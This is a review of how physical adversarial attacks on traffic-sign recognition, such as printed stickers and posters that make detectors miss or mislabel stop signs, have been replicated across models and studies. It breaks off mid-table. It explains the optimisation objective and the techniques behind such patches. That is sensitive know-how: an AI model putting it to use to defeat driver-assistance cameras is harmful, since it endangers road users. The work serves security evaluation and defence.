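# Replicating physical adversarial attacks on new detectors and updated driver-assistance systems

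## Physical attacks and the different ways of repeating them

A physical adversarial attack is an object or marking placed in a scene to make a computer-vision model err when a camera films it. Stickers on road signs are the standard example. Drivers will take a few black and white rectangles on a stop sign for vandalism, but a neural network may label the sign a speed limit or fail to detect it. These attacks are relevant to traffic sign recognition (TSR), the driver-assistance function that reads signs through a camera behind the windshield. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) found direct evidence of such cameras at 13 or more of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

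Researchers usually design an attack against one particular model. Developers replace that model within a few years, and carmakers update the software in cars already on the road, so finding out whether a published attack still works requires testing it again. People tend to call any such test a replication, but the word covers at least four different experiments, and a failure means something different in each.

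### From pattern to road

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 150 papers, divides a physical attack into four steps. The attacker computes a pattern digitally and manufactures it, a sensor captures it, and the captured image misleads the model. This procedure is cheap for road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) photographed a sign from several distances and angles, ran an optimisation program on the photographs, printed the result on an ordinary colour printer and stuck it on the sign. They named the method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). A print is called a patch if it covers part of the sign and a poster if it replaces the whole surface.

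The target was LISA-CNN, a classifier, which is a model that assigns a label to an image already cropped to the object. LISA-CNN was small even for its time. It had three convolutional layers and a final layer, took images of 32 by 32 pixels, and distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign.

A detector is harder to attack than a classifier because it also has to locate objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), by much of the same team, illustrates this with an attack on YOLO v2, then a leading real-time detector. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, each with a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. To hide a stop sign, a pattern has to keep the stop-sign score low in all 1,805 boxes, even as the sign moves from cell to cell while the car approaches.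 The team's first patterns failed as soon as the object moved from its original position in the image.

A complete traffic sign recognition (TSR) system first locates a sign and then classifies it. Much of the early work on detecting stop signs used general-purpose detectors instead. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) points out that YOLO trained on the common COCO image collection can detect stop signs but no other road signs. Results on such a detector may not carry over to a car.

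Attackers aim for different errors:

- A misclassification attack leaves the object in view but changes its label. With abstract-art patches from RP2 on a real stop sign, LISA-CNN output "Speed Limit 45" for all 15 photographs in a stationary test, and for 28 of 33 frames sampled from a video that the team shot from a moving car.
- A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected. Two rectangular patches on a stop sign kept YOLO v2 from detecting it in 146 of 230 outdoor video frames.
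- An appearing attack makes the model detect an object that does not exist. When Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a patch on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 detected stop signs there in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video.

These figures are per-frame success rates, the share of camera frames in which the attack works, but they are calculated over different sets of frames. Evtimov and colleagues counted a frame only if the classifier labelled the clean sign correctly from the same position. The YOLO v2 figure for hiding is the share of all frames in which the detector found no stop sign, so it includes any frame in which the detector would have missed a clean sign too. Neither figure measures system-level success, in which the attack changes what the whole product displays or does.

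### The objective

An optimiser finds the pattern by minimising a loss, much as in ordinary training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the pattern changes. With the mask that RP2 uses and the averaging that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced, the objective is

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[J\big(f_{\theta}(t(x+M\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_{p}$$

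Here $x$ is an image of the clean sign and $\delta$ is the pattern, a colour change for every pixel. The mask $M$ is 1 where the patch will sit and 0 everywhere else, so the optimiser cannot change the background. The function $t$ simulates one view by turning the sign with its patch into the picture a camera would take from a certain distance and angle in a certain light. $T$ is the distribution from which the program draws these views, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $f_{\theta}$ is the model with its trained weights $\theta$, and $y^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants. The loss $J$ shrinks as the model's output approaches $y^{*}$. The last term measures the size of the pattern in some norm $p$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. The attacker prints $\delta^{*}$, the pattern with the lowest total.

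For a hiding attack, Eykholt and colleagues replaced $J$ with the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any grid cell, and lowered it until it fell below the detector's threshold. Both RP2 papers also add a penalty for colours that printers cannot reproduce.

The averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step, the program draws fresh views, computes the loss for each, and changes the pattern to lower the average. Without EOT, the optimiser finds a pattern that works in one exact picture but loses its effect when the camera moves. Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern optimised towards the label "rifle". Out of 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 2 as a turtle, and 16 as something else. The attack was less successful on a baseball with the target label "espresso", which the classifier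 assigned to 59 out of 100 photographs.

Making an attack robust to a wider range of views in $T$ requires a larger change to the object, which is one reason why physical patches are plainly visible while digital attacks can consist of faint noise. $T$ also only approximates real conditions. Athalye and colleagues modelled lighting, camera noise and their printer's colour errors, and wrote that nobody can capture the true distribution without a perfect model of the physics. The RP2 team preferred to add part of the variation by hand, using real photographs taken at different distances and angles.

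It only later became possible to measure how good the proxy is. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed patches in seven real scenes and compared the outcomes with predictions from two methods. The older method pastes a warped patch into a flat image, and the newer one renders the patch inside a 3D reconstruction of the scene. Overall agreement with the photographs was 93.54% for the flat method and 99.30% for the reconstruction. In close views from a sharp angle, however, the flat method could predict high success where the real patch almost never worked. Because a patch cannot adapt after printing, Yuan and Zhang describe it by its "operational envelope", the set of viewpoints and distances at which it succeeds. In driving scenes, they found that the envelope also depends on the model under attack. If a patch fails in a re-test from a viewpoint where it did not work on its original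 target either, the failure reveals little about the newer system.

### Access to the target

The attacker needs full access to $f_{\theta}$, including its weights, to minimise the objective, because the optimiser backpropagates the gradient of the loss through the model to the pattern. An attack computed with this access is a white-box attack. Evtimov and colleagues deliberately assumed white-box access, on the principle that a defence should hold against an attacker who knows everything about the model.

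Nobody outside the company has white-box access to a commercial TSR system. Attackers usually compute the pattern on a surrogate model they can access and hope that it transfers to the closed one. Transfer attacks are usually less effective than white-box attacks, but Wang and colleagues treat them as the realistic route against production cars because there is no effective general method for reverse-engineering those systems.

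In an intermediate case, the target is closed but the attacker can run it and measure the result. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case, for objects that hide a car from a laser scanner. The algorithm uses the surrogate to choose the direction of each change, and keeps the change only if the loss on the real target falls. This takes many trials on the target, but a driver who tests a printed sign by watching the dashboard display can run very few.

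### Four experiments under one name

Suppose a paper reports a printed pattern that hides stop signs from a detector, and a second team wants to check the result. The team can do any of the following.

A study can rebuild an attack from the paper or its code and run it on the same model, which is a re-implementation. Wang and colleagues did this with RP2 before testing it on cars, and got a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. Re-implementation is sometimes harder. Cheng and colleagues complain that few studies of physical-object attacks on laser-based detection share their code or set-ups, and that differences in hardware hinder fair comparison.

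In a fixed-object re-test, researchers show the original pattern, unchanged, to a different or newer system. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), one side of an early dispute, reports a test of this kind. In a regenerated re-test, researchers use the published method to compute a new pattern for the newer system or a surrogate of it. They can also test one product before and after a vendor update, using the same object on the same stretch of road.

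| Experiment | What stays fixed | What varies | Question that the result answers | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-implementation | Method and target model | Team, code, printer, camera | Does the reported result hold in other hands? | Whether the fault lies in the original claim or in the rebuild |
| Fixed-object re-test | The pattern | Target model or product | Does this pattern also work on that system? | Whether a new pattern would work |
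| Regenerated re-test | The method | Target system, and with it the pattern | Can the method still produce a working pattern? | Whether a stronger method or a closer surrogate would succeed |
| Re-test after an update | Product, test object, test conditions | Software version | Did the effect of this attack change with the update? | Whether the weakness is gone or only this pattern has stopped working |

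A print that reliably hides a sign from a system proves that such an attack is possible, at least under the test conditions. A failed print is weaker evidence about the system because a different print might still work.

Standard scientific terms cover part of this table. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), reproducibility means consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions. Replicability means consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. Generalizability is the extent to which results apply in other contexts. The ACM, the main professional society in computing, defines the first two terms differently. It counts a result as reproduced if another team obtains it with the original team's artifacts, and as replicated if the other team builds everything independently. ACM's *New Changes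 to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words, so badges issued before the change use them in the opposite sense.

The ACM calls a re-implementation a reproduction when it runs the published code and a replication when it starts from the text of the paper. The other three experiments change the system under attack, so they are closer to tests of generalizability. Neither the ACM nor the National Academies has a term that distinguishes testing an old pattern on a new model from testing a new pattern on a new model, which is the distinction that matters most for physical attacks. The National Academies also make two points that apply here. A failed replication does not by itself mean anything was wrong with the original, and the result is often a degree of agreement rather than a pass or a fail.

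### A stop sign, detector A and detector B

Suppose an attacker uses detector A to compute a patch that hides a stop sign from A. Someone then films the patched sign and runs detector B on the video, and B detects the sign in nearly every frame. Is B safe from this kind of attack?

The objective above used A as $f_{\theta}$, so the optimiser lowered A's stop-sign score and did not use B's. The old print's failure against B therefore shows only that a pattern with a low score on A need not have a low score on B. Testing whether B is vulnerable requires substituting B for $f_{\theta}$, rerunning the optimisation and printing the new pattern. Even the conclusion about the old print requires checking that A still misses the sign in the new video, because a faded print or a bad camera angle would produce the same failure.

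Eykholt and colleagues ran their videos, made for YOLO v2, through a second detector, Faster R-CNN. Outdoors, the patches hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames but from Faster R-CNN in only 18.9%, and the poster's success rate fell from 72.5% to 40.2%. Indoors, the poster worked about equally well on both detectors (85.6% and 85.9%), so a team that had tested only in the laboratory would have reported perfect transfer. Faster R-CNN also output a sign only at a confidence of 80% or more, and a threshold that high should by itself make signs easier to hide.

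In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with full access to the model and reported success rates above 78% outdoors. The 18.9% alone could therefore have led someone to conclude wrongly that Faster R-CNN resists stickers on stop signs. Their study is not quite a regenerated re-test, since they used a stronger method under different conditions and evaluated appearing attacks as well as hiding attacks. A strict re-test would run RP2 itself on the weights of Faster R-CNN, print the new patches, and film them on the same sign from the same distances.

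## The 2017 dispute over stickered stop signs

The best-documented early failure to repeat a physical attack involved stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues made with RP2 in 2017. The signs fooled two classifiers. In October of that year, a team at the University of Illinois ran two detectors on the original photographs and videos of the signs, and both found the signs. The team also gave reasons to doubt that any printed pattern could reliably fool a detector. By April 2018, three teams, including the one at Illinois, had printed stop signs that a detector missed.

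### The original signs

The RP2 team printed a poster and stickers. The poster was a full-size stop sign, 30 inches across, with slight colour changes that made it look faded. The stickers imitated vandalism on a real sign, either as the words "LOVE HATE" or as black and white rectangles resembling abstract art. White areas had blurred into their neighbours when the team shrank its photographs, so the team made the stickers larger by hand than the program had computed and switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. The published success rates include these adjustments.

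The team attacked two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB*-CNN. The second was trained on a German collection of road signs in which the team had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. Both take 32-by-32-pixel images, so the team cropped each photograph to the sign and resized it before classification.

For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The viewing angle reached 60 degrees at 5 feet, but the camera faced the sign head-on from 25 feet onwards. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They then classified every tenth frame.

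| Object on the stop sign | Classifier | Wrong label sought | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| "LOVE HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | Not run |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB*-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 |

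The abstract-art stickers failed in drive-by frames taken within about 5 feet of the sign, too close for a car to brake in time. Evtimov and colleagues hypothesised that an attack that often succeeded in both tests would probably work "in most cases under real driving conditions".

### The Illinois tests

The Illinois team had been sceptical before it saw these signs. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) reported the team's own attacks on YOLO. The team photographed stop signs from a car, altered 100 of the images with each of three standard digital methods, printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. With one of these methods, which changes the image in many small steps, YOLO detected 29% of the altered prints from 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the clean ones. From 1.5 metres,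 the figures were 27% and 28%.

They concluded that distance destroys the pattern, so an approaching car would misread the sign only over a short stretch, and a majority vote over recent frames would correct the error. They also stuck larger prints on a real stop sign and drove towards it several times in a Lincoln MKZ. YOLO classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise detected the altered signs about as it did the clean prints.

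Lu and colleagues' results were weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints from 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to show an effect. They also computed each pattern for a single picture, without the averaging over views that RP2 uses. They acknowledged that their loss pushed YOLO's entire output towards zero, including the box coordinates, when only the stop-sign score mattered. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints. RP2 seemed to provide one, though only for classifiers.

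In the October test, reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, the Illinois researchers ran off-the-shelf versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs in the RP2 paper. They then ran them on the RP2 team's videos, first at low resolution and later at the full resolution that the team supplied on request. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph. In the videos, they detected signs with posters or stickers about as well as clean ones. YOLO failed on small, distant signs sooner than Faster R-CNN did, and it performed better on the full-resolution videos than on the low-resolution ones.

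This was an unusually clean re-test of a fixed object. The detectors processed the footage from the original experiments, so a faded print or a different camera cannot explain the result. The main gap is that the researchers published no frame counts for the videos, because they considered the effect too strong to need significance tests. In *Three Paper Thursday*, a post on a security research blog, Shepherd later gave the attack's success rate as zero percent, a figure the Illinois team had not reported.

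### The argument from cropping

Lu and his co-authors explained the result by the difference between the RP2 test procedure and a working detector:

1. A car's camera does not deliver neat crops of road signs. The RP2 team's cropping stands in for the step in which a detector finds the sign, so the results carry over to detectors only if the crop resembles a detector's box.
2. After a tight crop and a resize to 32 by 32 pixels, a sign 40 feet away fills the picture just as a sign 10 feet away does. The same procedure removes much of the slant of a sign seen from the side. The classifier hardly had to cope with distance and angle, apart from some loss of detail.
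3. Detectors place their boxes inexactly. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common threshold for a correct detection is 0.5, which a box of exactly the right size still reaches when it sits a third of its width to one side. A pattern would have to work wherever it lands in the box.
4. In a 32 by 32 image, an attacker needs to change few pixels. In the YOLO design that the researchers describe, each prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels.
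5. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box, so the surroundings can count as evidence for a stop sign. A tight crop removes them.

A pattern that fools a detector would therefore have to work despite changes in scale, angle, lighting and box position. The Illinois team saw no evidence that such patterns existed, and saw "quite good reasons they might not".

The researchers also made a more theoretical argument. If a classifier is accurate on ordinary test images, the images that fool it must occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. For a pattern to keep working as two viewing angles and the distance vary, that small part must contain a continuous three-dimensional set of misclassified images. Such an orderly set of errors would be surprising, but it might arise if the network has learned from many views of each object, because its errors would then carry over from one view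 to the next. The researchers could not rule this out, but they found it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed most of the variation between views.

The five points explain well why the RP2 signs did not fool YOLO, but they are much weaker evidence that future attacks will fail, because an attacker can add every condition on the list to the views the optimiser averages over. The Illinois team did not claim that detectors were immune, and they deliberately included the word "currently" in their title to be cautious.

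One of the RP2 authors commented under Shepherd's post that the team had never claimed to fool detectors and that there was "no reason to expect" the signs to do so. He added that the two teams had cleared up the misunderstanding. The RP2 paper reports only classification errors, but readers could reasonably take its prediction about real driving conditions to cover detection too, since a car has to find a sign before it can classify it.

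### Patterns computed for detectors

The first replies came in December 2017. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed a stop sign with two rectangular stickers designed to fool YOLO v2. In their short video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close to it. Faster R-CNN also missed it in many frames, although the team had not used that detector to compute the stickers. They gave no success rates and withheld the algorithm for a later paper. They did say that the new patterns needed to work wherever the sign appears in the image, which is close to the Illinois team's point about shifting boxes.

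In the same month, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reversed their own forecast in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each and marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame. This let them map one pattern onto the sign in all the frames and adjust it until Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score fell. They produced three patterns, printed them at full size, stuck them on a real sign and drove past.

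All three patterns worked when the researchers inserted them digitally into video, but two had almost no effect when printed. Faster R-CNN detected the first of these two printed signs in 121 of 185 frames and the second in 86 of 201, rates similar to those for a clean sign nearby. Only the third pattern, which had the most extreme colour changes, clearly reduced detection. The detector found that sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for the clean sign. The clean sign was also smaller, at 20 inches across rather than 30, which if anything should have made it harder to detect.

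The results depended heavily on the background. Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected the brighter version of the third print in 1 of 35 frames and the clean sign in 29 of 35. Against the sky, it missed the brighter print in every far and medium-distance frame, but it also missed the clean control sign in 35 of 37, so those frames provide almost no evidence about the attack. At close range against the sky, it detected the print in 22 of 24 frames.

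Lu and colleagues also tried confining the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would, but this worked only occasionally. They suggested that the box-prediction step acts as a natural defence, because every pattern that worked needed large changes to the sign.

Stronger evidence came in April 2018, when *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) used expectation over transformation to attack a version of Faster R-CNN. This detector first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one, so a pattern has to mislead the classification in all the regions that cover the sign. The gradient cannot pass through the step that discards overlapping regions. The team therefore ran the proposal stage, treated the surviving regions as fixed, changed the pattern to mislead the classifications there, and repeated the process. They altered only the red part of the sign,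 so people could still read "STOP".

They designed one pattern to be detected as a person, another as a sports ball, and a third with no target label. Following the RP2 team's set-up, they photographed the prints indoors from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. Faster R-CNN labelled the first print a person in 13 photographs. Its top label was something other than "stop sign" in 14 photographs of that print, 14 of the sports-ball print, and 11 of the untargeted print. Fainter versions of the patterns succeeded in only 2 to 8 of the 15 photographs.

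Outdoors, the team put each print next to a real stop sign and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It detected the "person" print as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and the other two prints in 0 of 445 and 0 of 367. Because the real sign was in the same frames, neither poor light nor distance can explain these misses.

Eykholt and colleagues published the RP2 team's full method at a workshop later in 2018. At each optimisation step, their program placed the sign at a random position and rotation in the scene. They also replaced the penalty on the pattern's size with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, because the earlier patterns were pixelated and lost their effect at a distance. The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was out of frame, whereas some of the poster's pattern always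 remained in view.

The three sets of outdoor results are hard to rank because the detectors, distances and controls differ. "Missed" means the detector did not detect a stop sign, even if it gave the object another label.

| Study | Detector attacked | Printed object | Missed the attacked sign | Missed a clean sign | Result on other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Most extreme of three posters | 63% of frames | 26% of frames | YOLO missed it in 50% of frames |
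| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | "Person" poster | 404 of 405 frames | 0 of 405 frames | Missed in 0 to 14 of 15 indoor photographs, depending on the detector |
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | Poster; stickers | 72.5%; 63.5% of frames | Not reported | Faster R-CNN missed them in 40.2%; 18.9% of frames |

Chen and colleagues tested transfer by running the indoor photographs through other detectors trained on the same image collection. One detector found a stop sign in only 1 of the 15 photographs of the "person" print, and another found one in all 15. Two teams that each tested this print on a single new detector could have published opposite conclusions. The untargeted print, which had worked well from the moving car, hardly transferred. Six of the seven other detectors found a stop sign in every photograph of it.

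### Why both sides had a point

The October test was correct, and none of the replies contradicts it, because all of them used new patterns. However, a single working print is enough to refute the inference that detectors might be hard to fool, and Chen and colleagues' drive-by videos contain several hundred frames of such prints beside a correctly detected control.

Of the three replies, only the RP2 team's comes close to a re-test with regenerated patterns, and the team had to change its method after its first patterns for YOLO v2 failed. Someone who tried the original RP2 method on a detector would probably have seen it fail, and might have taken the failure as confirmation of the Illinois team's doubts.

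Some of those doubts were justified. The detector attacks generally needed conspicuous changes, and Chen and colleagues thought people would probably notice theirs. But the RP2 team's two stickers show that an attacker does not always have to cover the whole sign, at least against YOLO v2.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, nevertheless still repeats the broader conclusion, describing adversarial road signs as currently not dangerous to object detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) more carefully limits the negative result to the attacks that Evtimov and colleagues had introduced.

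### Moving cameras and real cars

None of these experiments tested whether a car would fail to stop. Eykholt and colleagues began filming 30 feet from the sign. They estimated that a car travelling at 30 mph needs at least 45 feet to stop. A driving system that recognised the sign from 60 feet away could start braking before it came within the range where they had tested the stickers.

Chen and colleagues covered a longer approach. The majority vote over frames that the Illinois team suggested could not have recovered a sign that the detector reported in only 1 of 405 frames. But Chen and colleagues drove slowly through a parking lot, analysed video from an iPhone, and had full access to the detector. They doubted that a safety-critical system would use an off-the-shelf model that also detects sports balls. None of the three teams attacked a detector trained specifically on traffic signs.

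A carmaker's system also processes the camera image before detection and the detector's output afterwards, and Eykholt and colleagues left open how those steps would affect an attack. Attacks transferred poorly between public detectors, so there was little reason to assume that a print made for one would work on a closed commercial model. Wang and colleagues, who tested RP2 on production cars in 2024, found that earlier studies had generally evaluated only academic models.

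## Rebuilding an attack from its paper and code

The Illinois team could run its detectors on the RP2 team's own videos. Anyone without such footage has to rebuild the attack from the paper and any available code, as Wang and colleagues did with three sign attacks before testing production cars. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes in detail what this takes. They took the position of a security analyst judging how serious a published threat is. They chose the GRAPHITE attack because they considered it the most advanced of its kind and thought its documentation and code were sufficient.

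One team replicating an attack came within about two percentage points of the published figure on digital images, but its printed patch stopped working after the camera moved slightly.

### GRAPHITE on digital images

GRAPHITE, by Feng and colleagues, makes a classifier give a road sign a label the attacker chooses, and also decides where on the sign the patch should go. In the white-box version, the mask usually covers the whole image at first. The program computes a pattern for that area by averaging over simulated views (EoT), then measures the share of views in which the classifier outputs the chosen label, called the pattern's "EoT robustness". If this share reaches 80%, the program removes the parts of the mask where the gradients are low, since changes there hardly affect the output, and computes a new pattern for the remaining area. It repeats this until an attempt fails, then keeps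 the last pattern that worked.

Robustness in this sense is a success rate in simulation. A pattern can score well without anybody having printed it.

Hamon and Junklewitz attacked the same target as the original study, a basic classifier trained on the German sign collection GTSRB, and used ten of its classes. They reimplemented the attack from the paper and the released code. The paper did not describe every step precisely, and some settings, such as the step size, appeared only as defaults in the code. They also had to fix technical faults in the code. After these fixes, the images from the two implementations differed by 0.011 on average, about 3 of 255 colour levels. When they averaged over 10 simulated views instead of 100, the difference rose to 0.024.

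They then compared the average robustness over all pairs of true and target labels:

| Implementation | Simulated transformations | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | Default set | 77.53% |
| Hamon and Junklewitz | Default set | 75.37% |
| Hamon and Junklewitz | None | 68.44% |
| Hamon and Junklewitz | A different set | 54.97% |

The rebuild closely matches the original with the default set of transformations. A different set lowered its result by about 20 points, and Hamon and Junklewitz suspect that the attack partly overfits to the defaults. They write that they exchanged the transformations during the attack, but a figure caption suggests that they changed the views used to calculate robustness. Their suspicion fits the caption better. On either reading, the 77.53% result holds only for one choice of $T$, the distribution of views in the attack's objective.

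In a further digital test, the researchers altered one condition at a time. Robustness was 70% with no alteration, 35% in brighter images and 23% after a change of perspective. When they applied every kind of change at once, it fell to between 7% and 18%, depending on whether they raised or lowered brightness and saturation. They chose the strength of each change rather than measuring it on roads, so these figures are better for ranking the conditions than for predicting success outdoors.

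### GRAPHITE on a real sign

For the physical test, Hamon and Junklewitz stuck printed patches on a real European stop sign in a laboratory, as close as they could to the position GRAPHITE had computed. They used an office printer, ordinary paper and a Canon camera. The patches could fool the classifier, but slightly changing the camera's angle and direction was enough to undo the effect. Distance also mattered a great deal, and lighting much less. They intended the test to be qualitative and give no success rate.

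They report that they reproduced the published results, with considerable time and programming, but also that they could not "successfully reproduce current research results and establish a stable pipeline" for robust physical patches. These conclusions seem contradictory unless they refer to different stages of the work. The published results they matched are robustness figures from simulation. They never found a dependable way to turn a pattern that works in simulation into a print that keeps working on a real sign, even under laboratory conditions.

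The re-implementation therefore supports GRAPHITE's digital claim but does not settle whether the attack works physically. Hamon and Junklewitz did not compare their laboratory test with any physical result from the GRAPHITE team, and the problem could come from the method, the print or how they attached it.

Hamon and Junklewitz argue that an attack requiring so much effort should be rated a smaller threat, especially since random changes to a sign might do similar damage. This is reasonable for a newcomer with limited time, which is how they describe themselves, apart from their expertise. The argument applies less to a patient attacker. Everyone also needs less effort once somebody publishes a working tool, and they put their own code on a public Commission platform.

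### DPatch from a public library

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public code library, already includes two patch attacks on object detectors, DPatch and Robust DPatch. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the library's default settings to run DPatch against YOLOv3 and Robust DPatch against Faster R-CNN. They computed patches for five objects and measured the detector's confidence in each object without a patch, with the patch inserted digitally, and with the patch printed and stuck on. The camera stood half a metre away.

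| Attack and object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| DPatch, stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| DPatch, bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DPatch, cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| DPatch, potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| DPatch, average | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPatch, average of the same five objects | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

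On average, DPatch kept only about a fifth of its digital effect after printing, and Robust DPatch kept about a quarter. The printer was an industrial model that costs around $35,000, so poor equipment is unlikely to explain the loss.

Biton and colleagues looked for causes by comparing pixels. They found that 99% of pixels differed between a digital patch and a photograph of its print, but 78% also differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, because camera noise alters most pixels a little. The largest difference in any one pixel separates the two cases better. It averaged 221 of 255 levels for the prints and 75 for the repeated photographs, so printing evidently changes some colours drastically.

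They conclude that attackers must compute patches in the physical world, and propose a method in which a projector casts the pattern onto the object, a camera films it, and a program updates the pattern from the recording. The re-run is good evidence that a library's default settings do not produce a working printed patch, but it does not show that patches computed digitally can't work. The digital patches were weak to begin with, since YOLOv3 still gave the stop sign a confidence of 0.82, enough for most detectors to report it. Nobody had tuned the settings, and the printed patch for the cup did lower the confidence considerably. Chen and colleagues had also computed their stop-sign posters digitally, and those worked outdoors.

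### Other sign classifiers

GRAPHITE targeted a small classifier trained on a public dataset of signs, as is typical of the field. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) note in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* that even recent attacks usually target LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two networks used in RP2. Researchers also tend to train each network only on the dataset it is named after, so nobody could tell whether a high success rate came from the attack, the network or the data.

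Pavlitska and colleagues trained eight networks on both the American LISA and German GTSRB traffic-sign datasets. Three were standard sign classifiers: LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN, which realigns the image before classifying it. The other five were general-purpose image classifiers of comparable or smaller size. All eight labelled at least 96% of clean test images correctly. For each network, the team used its own variant of RP2 to compute new patterns in two versions, one inconspicuous and one plainly visible.

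The LISA-CNN design was the easiest to fool on digital images. The team reports that two of the general-purpose networks, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both versions, while ResNet18 and EfficientNet were more vulnerable. This comparison rests on limited evidence, because the published results give only one predicted label and confidence for each combination of network, sign and attack.

The team then printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows the share of attempts in which the network gave the label the attacker intended.

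| Network design | Training data | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the same network design went from always misreading the inconspicuous sign to almost never misreading it when only the training data changed. A team that rebuilt the attack on "LISA-CNN" but trained the network on German signs would have reported that the attack failed.

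Two statements in the paper go beyond this table. The text says the attack on CNN-STN worked in three of four physical cases, but the table shows it working in one. The conclusion says digital and physical experiments showed that the standard networks were more vulnerable than the general-purpose ones. However, the team tested the printed signs only on the standard networks, so only the digital results support that comparison.

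Pavlitska and colleagues used a different variant of RP2, without the original's real photographs and hand-enlarged stickers. Their 2.71% for GTSRB-CNN is therefore not a failed replication either, although RP2's stickers had done far better against a similar network. Their advice to test new attacks on more kinds of network is sound whatever the reason for the gap.

### How often the code exists and runs

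Hamon and Junklewitz could at least start from released code. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues looked for code from every machine-learning paper at the four leading security conferences over ten years and tried to run what they found. They allowed an hour of debugging and ten hours of training per paper, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. Many of the same researchers extended the work to four applied security conferences in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025).

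Newer audits rely on AI systems for checking. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language model to compare 100 papers from a leading machine-learning conference with their code. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited volunteers to use coding agents to reproduce papers from another such conference, with an automated judge to check the results. Abid reports on this project in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) audited papers that use language models to confirm software vulnerabilities.

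For driving, *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, counted released code without running it.

| Audit | Papers | With code or other material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
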